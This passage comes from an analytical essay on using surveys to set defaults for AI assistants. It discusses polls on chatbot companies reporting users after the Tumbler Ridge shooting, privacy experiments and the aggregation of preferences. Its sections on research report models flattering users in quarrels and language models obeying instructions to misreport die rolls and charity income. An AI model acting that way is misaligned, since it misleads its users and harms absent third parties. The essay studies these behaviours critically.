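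The philosopher Joshua May has argued that framing effects do not undermine moral beliefs, because they change only a minority of judgements and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, reply that even effects of that size would be a problem. In a survey, whether a small shift matters depends on how close the result is. A shift of 9 points left a majority in favour of diverting the train, but it would reverse the Moral Machine's 55 to 45 preference for pedestrians. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that wording can change how strongly people hold a view even when they keep it, which matters when designers have to weigh one preference against another.

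People whose answers change may still have settled views. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes the possibility that people have several stable intuitions that contradict each other. Many people probably believe both that an assistant should be loyal to its user and that it should not help anyone harm a stranger. Asking about "your assistant" may remind them of loyalty, while asking about "a company's product" may remind them of the stranger. Averaging the two results would not reveal a neutral opinion, because the average would depend on how often the researchers used each wording.

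No wording of these dilemmas seems neutral, but some wordings fit a particular decision better than others. For the deposit letter, a company could explain that its assistant can't tell honest tenants from dishonest ones, describe the law on false claims, and then ask whether the assistant should write every such letter, refuse them all or first ask for evidence. It should also randomly vary details that could reasonably be worded either way, such as whether respondents read about "the assistant" or "the company that trains it". If most people choose the same option in every version, the company can be fairly confident that the wording did not produce the result. If the majority choice changes between versions, the company would have to decide for itself which version describes its own decision most accurately.

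## Chatbot users who threaten others: polls after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, including children at a school. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. After the shooting, pollsters asked Canadians when a chatbot company should report its users.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered both a ban and a referral to the police. They banned the account for breaking the usage policy but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. The user had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*,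 a reprinted New York Times report. OpenAI found a second account once the killer's name became public, so the ban apparently didn't keep the killer off ChatGPT.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible over the preceding months, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account to the police. The same evidence could therefore lead to a ban or a referral, depending on the company's threshold. OpenAI promised to keep revising the criteria with the Canadian government, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who open new accounts, and direct people in distress to local help.

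The dispute continued after these promises. British Columbia's government was planning legal action over OpenAI's failure to notify police (Strickland, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). In September, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat report*, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press's 2026 report *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

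### Two polls with the same total

Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) includes a question about the case. The institute, a non-profit pollster, surveyed 4,005 Canadian adults from its online panel between 11 and 17 March and weighted the answers to match the census. It asked whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to tell Canadian authorities about "situations like this", in which a chatbot user discusses "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics". The table shows the percentage of all respondents, and of the youngest and oldest groups, who chose each answer.

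| Answer | All adults | Men 18–34 | Women 18–34 | Men 55+ | Women 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, even if it's potentially illegal | 32 | 17 | 25 | 43 | 46 |
| Yes, if it's illegal | 45 | 47 | 51 | 40 | 41 |
| No, not at all | 9 | 14 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Not sure or can't say | 15 | 21 | 19 | 10 | 11 |

The institute added the first two answers together and reported that three quarters of Canadians want companies to report users who break the law. But it's hard to know what the 45 percent had in mind, since discussing an illegal topic is usually legal. They may have meant conversations that are themselves a crime, admissions of a crime, or plans to commit one.

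These readings lead to different rules. In January 2025, a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, injuring seven bystanders. Five days earlier, he had asked ChatGPT how much of an explosive material he could legally buy. A rule limited to illegal activity could easily have missed that conversation, and perhaps the Tumbler Ridge account as well. Only the 32 percent clearly supported a rule broad enough to cover such cases.

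That rule would also cover many conversations that threaten nobody, such as questions about taking drugs or watching pirated films. Respondents who wanted companies to report threats of murder but not questions about drugs could not choose an answer that matched their view.

The Logic, a Canadian business and technology news site, asked its subscribers a narrower question: "Do you support the federal government requiring that chatbot companies report suspected violence?" El Shennawy reported in *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence* (2026) that 77 percent said yes, 10 percent said no and 13 percent were unsure. The article describes this as support for reporting suspected "imminent" violence, but the question in its chart omits that word. The article doesn't give the number of respondents.

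The two yes answers in the Angus Reid poll also add up to 77 percent, which is a coincidence. Angus Reid asked about illegality, while The Logic asked about violence. Someone who wants companies to report only proven crimes could answer "yes, if it's illegal" to Angus Reid and "no" to The Logic. Angus Reid's panel consists of volunteers, but the institute matched them to the population. The Logic's respondents were self-selected readers of a paid business publication, so their answers can't confirm a national figure.

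Most of The Logic's respondents wanted technology companies to search private conversations for signs of violence, even though fewer than 1 percent "greatly" trusted these companies to protect their personal information. Distrust can be a reason to support a legal duty, because a duty leaves companies less discretion. Companies would still have to decide what to treat as an imminent threat, and one reader was uneasy about this.

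Neither poll mentioned any downside for users, such as a loss of privacy. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026), conducted about two months before the shooting, 79 percent of 1,454 Canadian respondents were concerned about privacy and data collection when young people use chatbots. Large majorities express concern when asked about privacy and support reporting when asked about crime or violence, but none of these surveys made respondents choose between privacy and reporting.

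Canadians over 55 were about twice as likely as those under 35 to want companies to report even potentially illegal activity. Younger people may use chatbots more and find it easier to imagine being the user a company reports. That would fit the car experiments in which people's answers depended on whether they imagined being the passenger or the pedestrian, but the poll didn't test this explanation.

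### When users accept the sharing of their chats

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, approached the question from the user's side. They recruited 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly and showed each of them 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios randomly varied seven features:

- who received the conversations
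- where the recipient was based
- the purpose
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether the user had agreed or been told
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether they still contained identifying details

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them. The average appropriateness rating was 37.6. Not telling users lowered it by about 4 points compared with asking for their consent in advance. Keeping identifying details lowered it by 2 points, and sharing conversations without anonymising them lowered it by a little over 1 point.

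The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference to acceptance, even when the purpose named a public danger. Participants rated fighting terrorism as a purpose 1.4 points lower than improving the user's experience with AI. Given the standard error, the true effect probably lies between 3.6 points lower and 0.8 points higher.

A report to the police lacks most of the safeguards that mattered to participants, since it has to identify the user and may come without notice. Adding up the estimated effects gives a predicted rating of 41 for sharing all of a person's conversations with an American hospital to improve AI, with consent and every other safeguard. The predicted rating is 32 for sharing them with an American government agency to fight terrorism, without notice, anonymity or the removal of personal details. Both ratings are below the midpoint, and Tran and colleagues suggest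 that people may see any sharing as a problem, whoever receives the data.

The experiment is better evidence of how harmless users would feel if a reporting rule caught them by mistake than of whether users would protect a potential killer's privacy. None of the scenarios included a threat or a particular person in danger. Participants rated the use of their *own* conversations, and presumably very few of them had planned an attack.

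An experiment to measure how people weigh a user against a bystander would have to vary what each stands to lose. The user might face a ban in one version and a visit from the police in another, while the chance of an attack varied between one in a thousand and one in ten. Researchers could then estimate how much danger to the bystander people require before they accept each consequence for the user. Tran and colleagues varied only what the user stood to lose, and the two Canadian polls varied neither.

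### How many harmless users would a rule report?

Mistaken reports matter because very few users are planning violence. Suppose a country has 10 million chatbot users, of whom 20 are planning a serious attack. An automated system flags 90 percent of the planners and only one in a thousand of the others. That sounds accurate, but it flags 18 planners and about 10,000 harmless people. If $b$ is the share of users who are planning an attack, $s$ the share of planners flagged and $f$ the share of harmless users flagged, then the share of flags that are correct is

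$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{18}{18 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.2\%.$$

Human reviewers can improve on this. Under a strict standard, they might refer half of the flagged planners to the police and one in 500 of the harmless people. Under a looser standard, they might refer five in six planners and one in 20 harmless people.

| Rule | Planners reported | Harmless users reported |
|---|---|---|
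| Strict review | 9 | 20 |
| Looser review | 15 | 500 |
| Report every flag | 18 | 10,000 |

Switching from the strict standard to the looser one adds six planners and 480 harmless people to those reported, or 80 harmless people for each additional planner. Reporting every flag adds only three more planners, and more than 3,000 harmless people for each of them.

A report doesn't always stop an attack, and some planners would never have acted. If police prevented one attack for every ten additional planners reported, the looser standard would lead to 800 unnecessary police interviews per attack prevented, rather than 80. Many people would accept 80 to stop a school shooting. Even 800 might be worth it when an attack can kill eight people, but that is a much harder question than the one in either poll.

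The broader answer in the Angus Reid poll could mean reporting far more people. If one user in 50 discusses something potentially illegal in a given year, a rule that covers all of them would lead to 200,000 people being reported. Respondents had just been reminded of Tumbler Ridge and were probably not thinking of most of these users.

All of these numbers are invented, and the real ones would be larger for a service like ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users according to The Star. Reviewers may also be better or worse than the example assumes at telling people planning violence from people writing fiction. The public can't judge the trade-off without published figures on how many users a company reports and how many of those reports turn out to be justified.

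### A duty to warn or a duty of confidence

The main argument for a duty to warn is strong. OpenAI knew about the conversation, and its reviewers had judged it serious enough for a ban, but the people at the school didn't know and had no chance to protect themselves. A ban addresses misuse of the product but doesn't make the person less dangerous to others. A user's interest in privacy also seems weaker when the conversation is about harming someone else.

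Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told the Times that the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible. The police can compare a chat with records the company has never seen. He also said the company was reluctant to volunteer evidence that could make its technology look bad. If so, leaving the decision to the company gives it a reason to stay silent when its product was most involved. Marple wants the law to require companies to report suspicious activity, as banks do for transactions that may be linked to crime.

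According to The Star, US law generally stops technology companies from disclosing private conversations without a judge's permission, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. In those emergencies, companies may warn someone but are not required to. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, thinks companies have an ethical obligation to act but opposes a legal one. He argues that mandatory reporting could turn companies into agents of the government, which would make their investigations unreasonable searches under the US Constitution.

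In Canada, the law professor Michael Geist argued for confidentiality after the shooting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he warns that a low threshold for reporting users would expose them to police investigations and encourage companies to watch everyone more closely. He also doubts that a reporting rule would stop at chatbots, since companies handle emails, text messages and stored documents too. He would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and how many disclosures they make to the police each year. A paper from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy adds that reporting is a last resort, used only once harm is imminent, and that safer design could help earlier.

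Confidentiality may also protect bystanders. In Tran and colleagues' sample, 27 percent had used ChatGPT for mental health support. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot about them and calm down, or take its advice to get help. If they expect the chatbot to report them to the police, they may say nothing, and then nobody can help them or warn anyone. Their silence could offset some of the lives saved by reporting, but none of the evidence above shows how often this would happen.

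Most of these objections are much weaker against a narrow duty to report. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 998 and 911* summarises one such proposal, from the NYU Center on Tech Policy. Human reviewers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities. Companies would keep their discretion over content that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and would have no general duty to monitor users. This proposal resembles the strict standard in the invented example, under which 20 harmless people are reported instead of 10,000.

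OpenAI applied a similar standard in June 2025 and decided not to call the police, so a duty narrow enough to satisfy the critics might not have produced a warning in the case that prompted calls for such a duty. Covering that case would require acting on vaguer signs of danger, and so reporting more harmless people. Most people on both sides seem to accept that privacy should give way to a sufficiently clear threat, but they disagree about how clear it must be, which neither poll asked about.

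### What the assistant itself should do

Both polls covered reporting by companies, so they can't show whether people want the assistant to contact the police on its own, or how they want it to behave while the user is still typing. Chen and Xie's experiment suggests that people may judge a machine and its makers differently, so the polls' results may not apply to the assistant itself.

There are also practical reasons to separate the company's role from the assistant's. Zadig explained that judging a threat takes research into where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they seem able to carry it out. A company's investigators can spend hours on this. An assistant usually has only the conversation, and may not be able to tell a threat from a scene in a thriller. But it is talking to the user when a response might help, and it can refuse to give further information,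 try to calm the user down or suggest a crisis line.

Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, or Bill C-34, makes much the same distinction. The government introduced it on 10 June 2026 (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). If a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could cause death or serious injury, or talks of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The law firm Osler's summary, *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), lists no duty to report users to the police. Companies would have to publish their criteria for reporting users to the police, "if any", and statistics on the reports they make.

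The bill is therefore closer to Geist's position than to the majority in either poll. Some critics think it still goes too far. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that companies will treat the disclosure requirement as encouragement to hand over private chats, which police would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. Parliament could still change these provisions, as a House of Commons committee will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

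Requiring less evidence for an interruption than for a police report makes sense, because a mistaken interruption does much less harm. If the system in the invented example only showed its 10,000 harmless users a crisis line number, most would be annoyed for a minute. But interruption could also harm bystanders by ending a conversation that was calming a dangerous person down. Someone might reasonably want OpenAI's staff to call the police while ChatGPT keeps talking to the user.

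## What people reward when they are the user

The Canadians in these polls were judging someone else's conversation with a chatbot. People also judge assistants as users, by rating their answers and by choosing whether to use them again. If an assistant helps its user in a way that harms someone else, that person is usually absent and may never hear of it. For example, a user might describe a fight with a sister and ask who was right. The sister is the bystander, and the answer may affect whether she gets an apology.

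### Siding with the user in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on personal questions and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The researchers call this sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery.

One comparison by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) uses r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers took the top comment as the community's verdict and collected 2,000 posts in which it went against the writer. The models had to answer with the forum's abbreviation for "at fault" or "not at fault". On average, they judged the writer not at fault in 51 percent of cases. In an example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish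 on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The human rate in this comparison is zero because the researchers used only posts whose writers the forum had condemned. A second group of people who agreed with the forum four times out of five would clear the writer in 20 percent of these posts, and a coin flip would clear the writer in 50 percent. These posts alone therefore can't show whether a model favours its user or is bad at judging quarrels.

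The other evidence makes favouritism more likely. Cheng and colleagues report that the result held when they used paid online workers as the human baseline. They also tested the models on 3,027 open-ended requests for advice. Human advisers had endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. This comparison leaves out answers that took no clear side, which made up most of the typical model's answers. The headline figure of 49 seems to be the average of three results: 48 for the advice requests, 51 for the forum posts and 47 for statements about harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. If so, it is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio.

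Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to *Science* that strangers' judgements may not reflect real social life, where people flatter each other too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that the right baseline depends on the role people expect the AI to play. They chose people with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because many users see AI as neutral. Simanaitis (2026) quotes the exchange in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

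That seems the right choice for studying harm to bystanders. Friends often take each other's side, but people know this and can discount what they say. In one experiment, flattery affected participants more when they thought the adviser was objective.

### What the answer did to the quarrel

In two of the three experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the writer of a condemned post and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were after approval than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

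| Rating | First experiment with imagined quarrels | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair the relationship combined willingness to apologise, to do something to make things better and to change one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person. Of those who had received disapproving answers, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approving ones. This may be because the approving answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

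Participants also trusted the approving model 6 to 9 percent more. They trusted an answer less when told it came from an AI instead of a human, but this did not detectably weaken the effect on their willingness to make amends.

None of the experiments had a neutral adviser, so the results can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The real quarrels also had no community verdict. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and the disapproving model was wrong about them. The third experiment therefore shows that an AI's verdict influences its user, but not that the approving verdict was the mistaken one. A model that usually approves will still deprive the absent sister of some apologies she was owed.

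### Letting a machine do the cheating

An assistant that flatters its user harms the bystander indirectly. Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, who had worked on the car surveys, later helped study what people ask for when a machine can cheat for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants.

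Most of them used a die-roll task. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each result, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on up to six. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it in one of three ways:

- writing a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2"
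- choosing one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, which were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes
- setting a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit"

| How participants reported | Honest (percent, approximate) |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95 |
| Through written rules | 75 |
| Through example reports | 50 |
| Through the dial | 15 |

The results were similar in a second experiment in which participants could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues explain them by arguing that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit lets people leave the lie to the machine without spelling it out, as they would have to in a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Careless clicking could account for part of the low figure for the dial, since only one of its seven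 positions counted as honest.

In later experiments, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as they would to a chatbot. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they were no more likely to ask it of machines than of humans. When told to cheat fully, human agents obeyed about 40 percent of the time, although they earned more by obeying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 percent. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these rates may not describe current assistants.

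Only the researchers' budget suffered in the die-roll task, but in another task a charity could lose money. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. They rated their support for the charity at 5.7 out of 7 on average. About 78 percent of their instructions asked the agent to declare everything, so most people did not try to gain at the charity's expense. When told to declare nothing, 61 percent of machine agents and 26 percent of human agents complied, while 35 percent of each group declared the full income. The remaining humans mostly declared part of it, which machines rarely did.

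The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had less effect than an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message. A company can't write such a ban for every way of cheating a stranger, and users have no reason to add one. In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

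### Ratings without the bystander

These preferences can shape an assistant through its training. Developers commonly train a preference model, which learns from people's comparisons or ratings to predict which answers they will like, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. If the ratings come from users, the person who benefits from an answer is also the one who grades it. A simple model of such a rating is

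$$\text{rating} = u + \alpha\,\hat{b},$$

where $u$ is what the answer is worth to the user, $\hat{b}$ is what the user believes it does to the bystander, and $\alpha$ is how much the user cares about the bystander compared with themselves. Suppose a flattering answer is worth 1 to the user and costs the sister 3. A user who cares half as much about her as about themselves would rate it 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, if they knew the cost. If they think that she lost nothing, they rate it 1. Even a generous user can therefore reward an answer that does more harm than good.

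Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because every user leaves out the harm to the other person. It wouldn't help much if the sister used the same assistant, either. She would describe the fight from her side, be told she was right and rate her own conversation highly. The company would see two satisfied users and wouldn't know that neither had apologised.

Some evidence suggests that real ratings work this way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down, looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some of these, Claude called an absent person "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote complete messages for the user to send to a partner. Users gave potentially distorting conversations a thumbs up more often than average. But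 ratings were well below average when users had already acted on the advice, which they often regretted. Ratings can therefore reflect harm to a relationship, but only if the user notices it before rating. The study could not show how the same users would have rated a more balanced answer.

Refusing requests can also make people use a company's model less. The same model sometimes answers one request and refuses a nearly identical one, which Kireyev (2026) used as a natural experiment in *RAW*. In about half of the cases with enough data, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other cases showed no clear effect. Many of these refusals were not meant to protect a third party, but refusing for a bystander's sake probably risks the same reaction.

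Asking users for an ethical judgement instead of a satisfaction score may not solve the problem. In the user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants judged how ethically appropriate an assistant's responses were. The way it responded, for example by complying or refusing outright, explained about 22 percent of the variation in their judgements, while the user's intent explained 0.04 percent. Partial compliance annoyed participants much less than a flat refusal. For the deposit letter, an assistant could partially comply by writing only the parts that the tenant can document.

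Biased ratings do not have to produce a biased assistant. Sharma and colleagues used a preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite bad advice. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The share of answers that could disempower the user barely changed, so the model neither amplified nor corrected the problem. Developers also train on written principles, which can mention people who never rate answers.

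Another possible remedy is to check users' reactions before training on them. *WildReward* (2026), a method for training on users' reactions, uses a separate language model to decide whether a refused request was harmful. This could stop an angry user from teaching an assistant to help with violence. The check would probably miss the quarrel and the deposit letter, which look harmless without the other side's account.

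### Are choices better evidence than opinions?

One could reply that all this shows what people really want. Telling a pollster that assistants should be fair to strangers has no consequences for the respondent, but choosing an assistant does, as choosing a car does. On this view, a company should trust users' choices over their stated opinions, just as a carmaker might trust purchases over moral approval of cars that sacrifice their passengers.

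Small choices with real money can reveal something about how people behave elsewhere. Köbis and colleagues cite research in which cheating in die-roll tasks predicted fare-dodging on public transport and misconduct at school. A company also needs to know whether users will leave if it adopts a fairer default, and users' behavior is better evidence of that than their stated opinions.

However, choices don't reveal one fixed preference. In the die-roll experiments, honesty ranged from 95 percent when participants reported for themselves to 15 percent when they used the dial. A company that observed only one of these methods would conclude either that hardly anyone wants to cheat or that nearly everyone does. This difference is at least as large as the framing effects that make people distrust surveys.

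Users' choices also reflect only what users want. If a tenant picks the assistant that writes the most aggressive letters, the choice shows the tenant's preference but not that of the landlord, who has to deal with the letters. As with protective cars, the tenant can use such an assistant and support a rule against it without contradiction.

Much of the evidence about users also consists of stated opinions. Cheng and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to use the model again but did not observe whether they did. These answers differ from those in a public poll mainly in that the respondent has just received something from the assistant.

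### From imagined dilemmas to real mice

Surveys would still be a poor guide if people's answers to imagined dilemmas were unrelated to what they do in real ones. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn et al. (2018) tested this by putting 192 students in Belgium, one at a time, in a room with an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The five would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to divert it to the one. The students learned only afterwards that the machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students read about the same situation and said what they would do.

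In the real version, 84 percent pressed the button, compared with 66 percent of those who imagined it. According to Medical Xpress (2018), Bostyn suggested that people may give the most socially acceptable answer when they don't have to live with the consequences. Mayer and colleagues found no sign of this when they asked indirectly about a car dilemma, so this tendency may depend on the case.

All the students had also judged ten trolley-style dilemmas beforehand. Those who approved more of sacrificing one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no connection). The odds ratio for actually pressing it was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. The earlier answers did predict how much students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

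The study drew several critical commentaries. In reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019) reported that the real-life experiment had at least a 97 percent chance of detecting a connection as strong as the one for imagined choices. It could still have missed a weaker connection. The students also thought it 55 percent likely, on average, that no mouse would get a shock, so many of them doubted that their choice had real consequences.

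Setting a default depends less on predicting what each person would do than on knowing what most people favour. Answers to the imagined version correctly showed which choice the majority favoured, but underestimated the size of that majority. That is fairly reassuring, but the students had nothing to gain from either choice. Bostyn et al. also describe an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people could harm someone else for money, and were more willing to do so in reality than in imagination. Real stakes made people more selfish in that experiment, but more concerned with the total harm in the study of students. FeldmanHall's experiment is closer to the position of a user whose assistant can help them at a stranger's expense.

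In a similar test of assistants, researchers could ask tenants whether an assistant should exaggerate in a letter to their landlord about a deposit. Some weeks later, the researchers could offer the same tenants a letter that would earn them real money if it exaggerated. They would also need to ask the landlords, because the landlords' answers can't be inferred from the tenants' choices.

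## Turning survey answers into a decision rule

If a company asked both tenants and landlords about deposit letters, it would have two sets of answers and only one default to set. It would need a method for combining them, as would a carmaker that had surveyed passengers and pedestrians. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed such a method and applied it to answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine. It has four steps:

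1. Ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each person's preferences to their choices.
3. Average these models into one.
4. When a dilemma arises, take the option that the averaged model ranks first.

The car would use this rule only when it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't specify what to do.

### From choices to weights

In the Moral Machine data, 23 numbers describe each outcome: one for passengers or pedestrians, one for legal or illegal crossing, one for each of the 20 characters and one for the total number of victims. The model gives each respondent a weight for each of these features. If $x$ is the list of an outcome's features and $\beta_i$ is the list of respondent $i$'s weights, the outcome's score is $\beta_i \cdot x$, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. People don't always choose the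 outcome with the higher score, so the model predicts a probability:

$$P(i \text{ chooses } x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big).$$

The function $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 84 percent and 2 gives 98 percent. A program finds the weights that make the respondent's actual choices most probable. The averaged model then uses

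$$\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of respondents, and the car takes the option with the highest $\bar\beta \cdot x$. Averaging in advance saves time, because a car can't consult a million models in the split second before a crash.

The data contained 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. To test the averaging step, Noothigattu and colleagues generated 3,000 dilemmas and compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a simulated vote among the individual models. The vote was a Borda count, in which an option earns points for its place in each model's ranking. With two options, this is the same as a majority vote. The averaged model's choice matched the winner in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 percent of those with ten.

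These figures measure how well the average matches the vote, but not how well either reflects what people think. Both use the same fitted models, so they could agree just as often if the models were wrong about everyone. In a separate simulation with known true weights, models fitted to 30 choices per person picked the right winner 84.3 percent of the time, but the website collected fewer than half as many choices from each visitor. The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people. That seems plausible for careless clicks, but not for bias from who visited the site.

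The system also depends on which questions the website asked. Bigman and Gray found that nearly everyone wanted cars to ignore sex when given that option, but a model fitted to forced choices will probably learn to favour women slightly. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that using gender and profession is contentious, and that the data don't cover probabilities or degrees of harm.

### Three respondents, two answers

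In an invented example, an assistant must harm either its user or a bystander, and the two harms would be equally bad. The table shows how heavily three respondents weigh each harm.

| Respondent | Harm to the user | Harm to a bystander | Protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | User |
| Second | 2 | 1 | User |
| Third | 1 | 6 | Bystander |
| Average | 1.67 | 2.67 | Bystander |

A majority would protect the user, but a rule based on the averaged weights would protect the bystander. The conflict remains under the formula, which predicts that the first two respondents would each protect the user 84 percent of the time and the third almost never would, giving the user about 56 percent of the votes. This kind of disagreement occurred in 1.8 percent of the two-option dilemmas in the test, and it is probably more common when opinion is closely divided, as it was between passengers and pedestrians.

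A majority vote counts how many people are on each side, while an average also counts how far apart each person's weights are. If the weights measured how much people cared, there would be a good case for the average. The third respondent would lose 5 points on their own scale if overruled, while the other two would lose 1 point each.

However, someone who spares the bystander every time gets a large fitted weight, whether they feel strongly about it or just follow a simple rule. With only 14 choices and 23 features, some set of weights usually fits all of a person's choices, and doubling those weights makes the fit even better. The choices alone therefore can't determine how large the weights should be, even though their size determines how much the person influences the average.

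One remedy is to rescale everyone's weights to the same size before averaging, but in a close case the choice of rescaling method, which few people would notice, can decide who gets hurt. If each person's weights must add up to 1, the averages are 0.49 for the user and 0.51 for the bystander, so the assistant protects the bystander. If the squares of the weights must add up to 1, the averages are 0.65 for the user and 0.63 for the bystander, so the assistant protects the user. The respondents' answers give no reason to prefer either method.

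Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a wide class of voting rules would all accept the option that the averaged model scores highest, and conclude that it doesn't matter which of these rules a designer uses. This is correct once there is a single model, but the averaging that produces that model already determines whether the third respondent outweighs the other two.

Chatbot makers face the same problem, even if they never hold a vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of recent research, treats training on human feedback as a way of combining many people's preferences into one decision. Fitting a single preference model to everyone's ratings is one way to do this.

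### What happens to a minority

The third respondent prevailed only because of their large weights. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a model in which everyone's weights have the same overall size and the population is split into a majority and a minority, each in full agreement internally. Even when people answer honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and it does worse as the groups disagree more. By the paper's formula, a minority of 30 percent wins 28 percent of disputes if the groups disagree about a third of all cases, but only 13 percent if they disagree about five sixths.

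Deciding each case by majority vote would be even harsher on the minority, which in this model would always lose. Averaging is therefore a compromise between the groups, though not a proportional one.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the first two respondents in the example claimed weights of 10 and 1 instead of 2 and 1, the averages would be 7 for the user and 2.67 for the bystander, and they would get their way. The third respondent could exaggerate in return. Feffer and colleagues show that if this contest reaches a point where neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. They discuss an alternative in which a randomly chosen person's preferences decide. Nobody would have a reason to exaggerate, and if a new person were drawn for each case, each group would win its proportional share of disputes in the long run. But two tenants with identical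 requests could get different treatment, which would be hard to defend to the one who lost.

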